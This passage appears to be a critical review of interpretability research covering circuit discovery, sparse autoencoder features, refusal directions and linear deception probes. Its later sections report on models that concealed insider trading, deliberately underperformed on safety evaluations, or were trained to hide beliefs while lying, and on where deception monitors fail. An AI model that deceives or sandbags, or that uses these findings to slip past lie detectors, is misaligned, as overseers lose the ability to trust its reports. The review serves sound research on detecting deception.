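Two analysts could also disagree because the model contains several sufficient circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using the same model and task as Mahale. They trained a search to find a circuit that performs IOI with all other edges set to zero, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing edges.

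The two circuits they report have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. Circuits with little overlap can therefore give the same answers, so Mahale's median overlap of 4% does not by itself show that the circuits behave differently.

Chen and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that the model normally supports a task through many nearly separate mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes. A search trained to succeed at the task might also assemble routes that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues found with patched directions.

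In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined small groups of neurons using questions that require two facts, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the country could switch the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models, the full group switched the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer on their own.

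Such alternatives existed for 13 of the model's 15 less confident answers but only 4 of its 13 more confident ones. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory. If the pattern holds, analysts should agree more easily about behaviours that the model performs with confidence.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how the choice of ablation can create a disagreement. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for choosing between two capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing them with activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. An analyst who used the first method could report that the neurons matter for capital cities, while one who used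 the second could report that they carry no information about which city is right.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Analysts who use the same method can still disagree if their prompts contain different mixtures of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined addition with the box task and showed that a search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit that scores well on both tasks. The usual procedure averages each edge's score over all prompts, so it returns a single circuit even if the model uses a different mechanism for half the prompts.

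Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which sorts the prompts into groups before searching for a circuit in each. Their version scores every edge on every prompt and records which edges matter most. A clustering algorithm then groups prompts that rely on similar edges, without using task or variant labels.

This worked well for separate tasks. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the algorithm formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the IOI groups did well on IOI prompts and poorly on the sequences, and circuits from the sequence groups did the reverse. Random groups produced circuits that worked on both tasks, which hid the difference.

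Variants of a single task were harder to separate. Evidence of different mechanisms was strongest for the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. Clustering largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random grouping produced some such difference in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

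Edge overlap is a poor guide to which variants differ. The median overlap was 45% for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 55% where one did and 54% where both did. An analyst who found 50% overlap between two circuits could not tell from that whether they described one mechanism or two.

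## Are the sparse autoencoder features chosen for a concept about that concept?

Analysts who search for circuits in GPT-2 small start from the same heads and MLPs. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first have to train it, and two researchers can end up with different features to study. They then pick a few features out of tens of thousands and give them names like "reasoning" or "deception". A monitor built on a "deception" feature is useful only if the feature responds to deception.

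### From activations to a named feature

SAE's *encoder* turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $a$, nearly all of them zero. Its *decoder* then rebuilds $x$ by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ sets small values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few features active. Nothing in this objective mentions concepts, so researchers have to find the link between features and concepts afterwards. They have used much the same steps for reasoning, harmful requests and misaligned "personas":

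| Step | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|
| Train the dictionary | Layer, type of SAE, number of features, how many may be active, amount of data, random seed |
| Contrast two sets of text | Which texts represent the concept, and which represent its absence |
| Rank the features | Difference in average activation, AUROC, probe weight or effect of ablation; how many features to keep |
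| Read the top examples | Which body of text; only the strongest examples or a range |
| Write a label | A person or a language model; how specific to be |
| Steer with the feature | Strength, token positions and how to score the result |

Testing a feature on new prompts will show whether it ranked first by luck, but not whether it tracks something else that differs between the two sets of text, such as style or vocabulary.

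### Dictionaries with random parts

SAEs can score well on interpretability even when the network has random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, kept the trained network (Gemma-2-2B) and made part of the SAE random. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. A second fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained the decoder, so which texts activated each feature depended on chance and a trained threshold. A third trained the decoder directions but kept them within a limited distance of their random starting points.

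The study scored the dictionaries in several ways. The interpretability score again measures how accurate a feature's label is. The probing score measures how well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a text's language, from a single feature. For causal editing, researchers swap feature activations between cities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and check whether this changes the country the model gives for the city but not the city's other attributes.

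| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the study's main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (against 0.72). But the comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. The probing score comes from the dictionary with a fully random decoder, which does much worse than a trained SAE on editing.

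The directions in the "close to random" decoder can also change substantially during training. Each must keep a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It can still reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction perpendicular to the start. That is a large change, since two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

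Across the layers, models and SAE types in the study, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training therefore helps, but a good score alone doesn't show that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts. The study presents this as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most common ones. This suggests that SAEs may miss concepts that rarely come up in the training text.

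### Reasoning, or the word "wait"?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that the usual pipeline selects for reasoning. They kept the 100 features whose activation differed most, in standard deviations, between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly into the web text. A feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond to a stray "wait" or "therefore" in a passage that contains no reasoning.

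Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes an effect easier to find.

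They then checked 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, over up to ten rounds, to guess what it detected, write text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrase real reasoning so that it should not activate it. None of the features met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook. The definition is strict, though, and a determined search would probably find counterexamples for many features that are useful in practice.

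Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours such cues. Suppose reasoning text always adds a cue of size 1 along one direction, because certain words, such as "wait", recur. The rest of the reasoning also has a total size of 1, but it varies across 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every feature's activation by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the other directions together keep about 1% of their squared size. This is an idealised model of an SAE, but it explains why a feature can separate the two sets of text so well without representing what the researcher had in mind.

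The team also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the features. They describe the changes as minimal, yet steering with one feature cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. They added that feature at twice its maximum normal strength, so the drop may only mean that they damaged the model. These results do not rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features.

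### Labels that are too broad

A label can also be roughly right but too broad. Reading the texts that activate a feature doesn't reveal the similar texts that don't. For each feature, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new passages resembling the texts that activate it, and counted how many of the new passages activated it too.

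Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that did not activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the new passages were fair tests.

Most of the features that Tian and colleagues tested did well, but they had to exclude about four fifths of the features they sampled, including the rare ones. Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average. A "harmful request" feature that misses half of all harmful requests would be a poor detector, even if its top examples look convincing.

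### Another seed, another dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the matched features as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and decoder direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

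In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared with a dictionary trained from a different random seed. The share was 42% for a dictionary of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features without a match had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had excellent labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was almost unrelated.

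The overlap in features also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises large activations, found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

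Two dictionaries could still divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They found that unstable features together cover much the same space from run to run, and that stable features account for most of the reconstruction of the activations. That is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to name a single feature.

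Training SAEs on more data makes their features more reproducible but barely changes the usual scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were already close to the reference with 5 million, so a researcher who checked only those scores would not notice that nearly all the individual features were different.

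### Why the most important features can be the least reproducible

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the features most important to a model's predictions tended not to reappear in other runs in seven of ten models. They ranked features by how much the predictions worsened when they ablated each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

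They traced this to *massive activations*, enormous values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of them, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers lies along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. Suppose it has to produce the vector (6, 0):

- One feature pointing along (1, 0) can do it with an activation of 6.
- Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can do it with an activation of 5 each. Their second components, 4 and −4, cancel out.

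Many modern SAEs limit how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so training does little to favor the first solution. Different seeds produce different sets of partly aligned features. Ablating one of the two features above leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4), which is wrong in both dimensions. The large error makes the feature look important, but much of the damage occurs because the two features no longer cancel in the second dimension. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models. Removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

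A small penalty on the size of activations favours the single aligned feature, because its activation is 6, while the other two features' activations total 10. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of reproducible features in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised that share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

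The problem also distorts the standard measure of reconstruction. The team's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Not every model is affected. In the two Gemma 2 models, which many SAE studies use, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features reappeared, a higher share than in the dictionary as a whole. An analyst can't know in advance whether a model is affected, so a ranking by ablation needs at least one repeat with another seed.

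### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Researchers who screen SAE features can control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among their findings), just as fMRI researchers can when they test thousands of voxels. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) did this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that serve as a null baseline.

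1. Make a knockoff of every feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels.
2. Train one classifier on the originals and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the original's weight to get $W_j$.
4. Keep the features with $W_j$ above a threshold $t$.

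A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features are above $t$. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M and tested which ones help predict whether a film review is positive. The knockoff method kept 129, or 25%. At most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by at least the margin required for selection, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and one more would exceed the 10% limit.

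This is a sensible way to screen features, but its null hypothesis is much narrower than the word "real" in the title suggests. The null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about the review's sentiment beyond what the other features provide. Rejecting it doesn't show that the feature means "positive sentiment", because a feature for the word "terrible" would also pass the test. It also doesn't show that the model uses the feature or even learned it. A probe can predict sentiment from a randomised BERT, so some features of an untrained network might well pass too.

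Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A feature could detect film titles well and have nothing to do with sentiment. Two features that carry the same information could both fail, since neither adds anything to the other. Enkhbayar also calls the features with the most negative scores misleading, although the method relies on useless features getting negative scores by chance.

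The 10% guarantee is also approximate, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if feature activations followed a bell curve, but many features are zero on most inputs. The study used one small model and one seed.

### Does a feature that tracks a behaviour also change it?

Ranking features by how well they track a concept is a questionable way to choose features for steering. Suppose two numbers in a network are always equal, but only the second affects the output. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect on the output.

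*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary prompts show only how the output changes along the directions in which activations normally vary. If an intervention pushes the activations in another direction, no statistic computed from those prompts can determine even whether the output will rise or fall. The model's gradient provides the missing information and takes one backward pass per prompt to compute.

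Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four language models to test how well the gradient and the probe predicted the effects. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored this low partly because it used only the last token, where many of the features are never active. It therefore often predicted no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

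In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. The team picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Gradients predict the effects of small changes well, but when Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum normal activation, the predictions were off by more than half for most features. The team still recommends using discovery scores to find candidates, as long as researchers then measure the effect of the intervention they plan to use.

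In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had already shown that better selection makes SAE features more useful. They distinguish *input features*, which detect something in the text, from *output features*, which make certain words more likely. Few features are both. One feature in Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary", but steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with another feature made the model write fluently about hair.

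To find output features, Arad and colleagues amplify each feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and check whether the words its decoder direction promotes become more likely. Their first success measure counts those same words in the steered text, so it is partly circular. Stronger evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark that scores whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

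| Steering method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench's developers reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, unfiltered, in Arad and colleagues' own test | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, only features with high output scores | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Best method that trains on examples of the concept and edits activations as SAEs do | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

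Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results, but selecting features improves results by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 over their own unfiltered test. These averages cover different sets of concepts, because the filter drops concepts whose features don't pass. Choosing features by their effect does help, and SAEs' poor reputation for steering comes partly from choosing features by what activates them. An ordinary prompt still works about twice as well as the selected features.

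### Can benchmarks identify a better dictionary?

Researchers could reduce these problems by building better SAEs, but they need a reliable way to tell which SAEs are better. Most use SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes the probing and causal editing tests above. Chanin audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026).

Retesting the same SAE with a new random seed can change its score. For probing with a single feature, Chanin estimates that the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the random-dictionary study is smaller. That study averaged three seeds, so its comparison is more precise than one between single runs, but many claims about new SAE designs are based on gaps of this size.

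Two of the tests have more serious faults. Both ablate features linked to one property and check that classifiers for other properties still work. At some settings, SAEs scored lower as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Using artificial data with known features, Chanin found that better SAEs scored lower on one of the two tests when it ablated many features at once.

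Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the designs with confidence, and four of those measure only reconstruction. On many of the other measures, a different design scored best with each seed. The most reliable test of concepts was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, which suggests that much of the noise comes from testing on too few concepts.

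### Using features as leads

A feature can be valuable even if its label is wrong or training with another seed would not reproduce it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

Suppose a company wants to know why a model gives some job applications higher scores than others. A researcher finds an SAE feature that is more active on the high-scoring ones and labels it "mentions of team sports". They can then add or remove a mention of team sports in new applications and see whether the scores change. This test doesn't use the SAE, so faults in the SAE's dictionary can't affect the result, and a wrong label wastes only a little of the researcher's time.

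A safety auditor can use a dictionary in the same way to find behaviours worth testing. Failing to find a deception feature is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a dictionary trained with a different random seed might contain such a feature.

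## Do findings about refusal and deception survive a change of analysis?

An auditor who wants to rely on a claim such as "this direction controls refusal" or "this probe detects lies" can put it through four checks:

1. Does the claim hold under other defensible specifications?
2. Does it hold on held-out data of a different kind, and not just on new examples of the same kind?
3. Does the effect clearly exceed what a suitable null produces?
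4. Have independent researchers found the same thing?

Most of these claims have a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a researcher can read a property from a model's activations, or change a behaviour by altering them. The strong form is that the researcher has found the mechanism behind the behaviour, or the only one. Being able to change a behaviour reveals little about the mechanism that normally produces it.

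### One direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They found each model's direction by subtracting its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

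The subtraction gives a different direction at every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on validation prompts, looking for a large effect on refusal and little effect on anything else, then tested the best one on other prompts. This avoids the circularity of reporting the best score from the search. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) took similar care with its refusal direction, building it from 64 development scenes, freezing it before the main analysis, and confirming the choice of layer on an independent set.

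The weak form of the claim, that a refusal direction exists, has held up well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found such a direction in three small models, and the result held under resampling and on two outside sets of trivia questions. The direction was visible even in a *principal component analysis* (PCA), which uses no labels and finds the directions along which activations vary most. In two of the models, intervening on the direction made every answer open with a refusal.

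The same paper also tested whether a probe can predict from a model's activations if its answer will be correct. With identical data and code, Llama's activations seemed to contain substantial information about its accuracy, while on one of the tests Qwen's added nothing to what features of the prompt already predicted. The refusal result is therefore unusually stable, though it concerns only the opening words of an answer, not everything that leads a model to refuse.

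The strong form of the claim was challenged within a year. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of the challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

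### Eleven directions with similar effects

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. They drew on four benchmarks for 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each category in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

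In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99.

A similarity of 0.5 might suggest that the categories have a lot in common, but zero is the wrong baseline here. For ten of the 11 directions, the team subtracted an average over benign prompts from the same pool. Suppose that the averages for two refusal categories, *a* and *b*, and the benign average, *c*, are perpendicular to one another and all have length 1. Then:

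$$\cos(a-c,\ b-c) = \frac{|c|^2}{|a-c|\,|b-c|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

In an idealised case, two categories with nothing in common would have a similarity of 0.5 because both directions contain the same benign average. The similarities alone are therefore not evidence of a shared refusal component.

Joad and colleagues' main evidence for such a component is that steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. On Gemma, the strongest steering made the model refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of benign ones. But when a model refuses almost everything, all directions that work at all will look alike. At a weaker setting, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. The directions therefore differ at least in how strongly they act, though they could still all turn the same "knob", as the team argues.

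The team also repeated the Gemma experiment with up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32, and no refusal rate changed by more than four percentage points. This check is limited because it varied only the sample size, it used the strongest push, and seven of the 11 categories had fewer than 128 prompts. The high similarity between separate samples is better evidence that 32 prompts are enough.

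Suppressing a direction had less uniform effects than adding one. With the safety direction suppressed, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds. But they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, such as vague or impossible ones, so a single safety direction does not account for those refusals.

A result in an appendix poses a more serious problem for the strong claim. The usual direction compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, so it mixes harm with refusal. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from harmless requests alone, comparing those the model wrongly refused with those it answered. If the usual direction represented refusal itself, the two should be similar, but their similarity was only about 0.10. The harmless-only direction was less stable from sample to sample, which may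 partly explain the low similarity. Still, the usual direction may largely represent harm. If so, adding it would produce refusals by making the model treat the request as harmful, and the steering results would look much the same.

Directions built from random SAE features had much weaker effects, so the result does not come from pushing the model in an arbitrary direction. A stricter control would build directions from 11 harmless topics, such as cooking and football, by subtracting the same benign average from each. If those directions also caused refusals, the shared effect would come from moving away from the benign prompts.

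The models in this re-examination have at most about 9 billion parameters, while the original study included much larger ones. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion parameters.

### How a deception probe works

A refusal is easy to recognise in a model's output, but a successful lie looks like an honest answer. Researchers therefore try to detect lies from activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the most common recipe:

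1. Write two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person.
2. After each instruction, insert the same factual statement as the model's answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot learn from the text whether the statement is true.
4. Record the activations at one layer and train a classifier to tell which instruction came before them.
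5. To score a new answer, average the probe's output over its tokens.

Researchers then report the AUROC, or they set a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers and report the share of deceptive answers above it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, introduced this recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, they trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B, and logistic regression worked best. They tested the probes on a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROCs were above 0.96. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing dataset.

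In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that last figure only by setting the threshold as the original paper's code did, which differed from the method the paper described. The paper described averaging the probe's output over each answer and setting the threshold from those averages. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the answers, which gives long answers more weight. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. This correction leaves the AUROC unchanged because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

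### A multiverse of 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of four choices and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions (the *system prompt*) | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
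| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Not explained by these choices separately | 23.6% | 18.4% |

This is in effect a multiverse analysis, though it doesn't use the term. If every laboratory used the same system prompt, 29.4% of the variance would remain on Gemma, so the standard deviation of the AUROC would fall to $\sqrt{0.294} = 0.54$ of its original size. If they instead all used the same layer, it would fall only to 0.99. A paper that compares many layers but uses one system prompt has therefore tested the choice that affects the AUROC much less.

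As in any multiverse analysis, how much each choice explains depends on the options compared. The team wrote 57 pairs of instructions, including seven controls for non-deceptive behaviours such as joking, but compared only three layers. A wider range of layers might have explained more.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the system prompt dominates because probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier's task is to tell which system prompt was used, so changing the prompts changes what it learns. This would be true whether or not the model represents anything like intent.

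The analysis also leaves out the choice of test data, which has a large effect. With the original instructions, the probe's AUROC on Gemma averaged 0.689 across ten datasets and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the dataset where it scored 0.374, the probe tended to give honest answers *higher* deception scores than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. An AUROC of 0.96 therefore describes one system prompt on one dataset for one model. To know what to expect elsewhere, a reader needs the range over defensible prompts and several kinds of lie.

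Testing on held-out data from the same dataset would not have revealed this, because each probe had learned to recognise the lies in its own dataset. When the team trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

Choosing better instructions helps, but the measured improvement depends on which data are used to choose them. The team selected one probe on separate validation examples, and it raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 deception-specific probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that selection used the test results. The team disclosed this and checked it by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. The advantage is therefore not all luck, but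 rankings don't show how much of the 0.108 improvement would remain if the probes were chosen without the test results.

### Detecting lies or detecting prompts

A deception probe can also succeed by recognising the prompts researchers used to elicit the lies. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The AUROC was 1.0 in every case. Although the subjects differed, all the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A suitable null would propose the same game but tell the model to answer truthfully.

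Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge factual statements either honestly or dishonestly. A PCA of Llama-3.1-8B's activations clearly separated true from false statements when these were simple statements about cities, but the two groups overlapped at every layer for two sets of more varied claims.

Long and colleagues also found that deceptive instructions changed which SAE features were active, even for the varied claims. Some change is inevitable when the instructions contain different words. Their neutral instructions partly control for this, since they produced activations close to those under truthful instructions. A better control would be an equally unusual instruction unrelated to honesty. A feature that changes in one setting may also not be a useful detector in another. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025),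 for example, SAE features labelled "deception" failed to flag strategic lies.

### Larger models and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used 64 instructions that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, and chose the detectors' settings using a separate set of instructions and questions. The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo-style probe had a median of 0.84, and all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This result independently confirms that probes can detect lies that a prompt asks for, including in models far larger than those in the earlier studies.

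Safety researchers worry more about models that learn in training to hide something. To study this, they deliberately train models to have hidden behaviours. But a model trained to say that the sky is green isn't lying if it believes this or has only learned to repeat the words. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. The labels in one earlier dataset were also doubtful, since an automated check contradicted 34% of the labels that marked answers as lies.

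The team therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Some, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the models had learned more than memorised denials, the team gave them new tasks where the belief would matter, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, which marks gender.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
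|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

How well the Apollo-style probe appears to work depends on the metric. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing, because the threshold the team had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated trained lies from honest answers. The lies still tended to get higher scores, however, and the AUROC was 0.75. The probe might therefore help an auditor choose which answers to inspect first, but it would be almost useless for deciding whether a given answer is a lie.

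Training explains only part of the drop. When the team prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender, the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50, so it handles this kind of lie badly whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from training.

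A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly circular, because the team had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. As they acknowledge, this selected for models that such a judge could catch.

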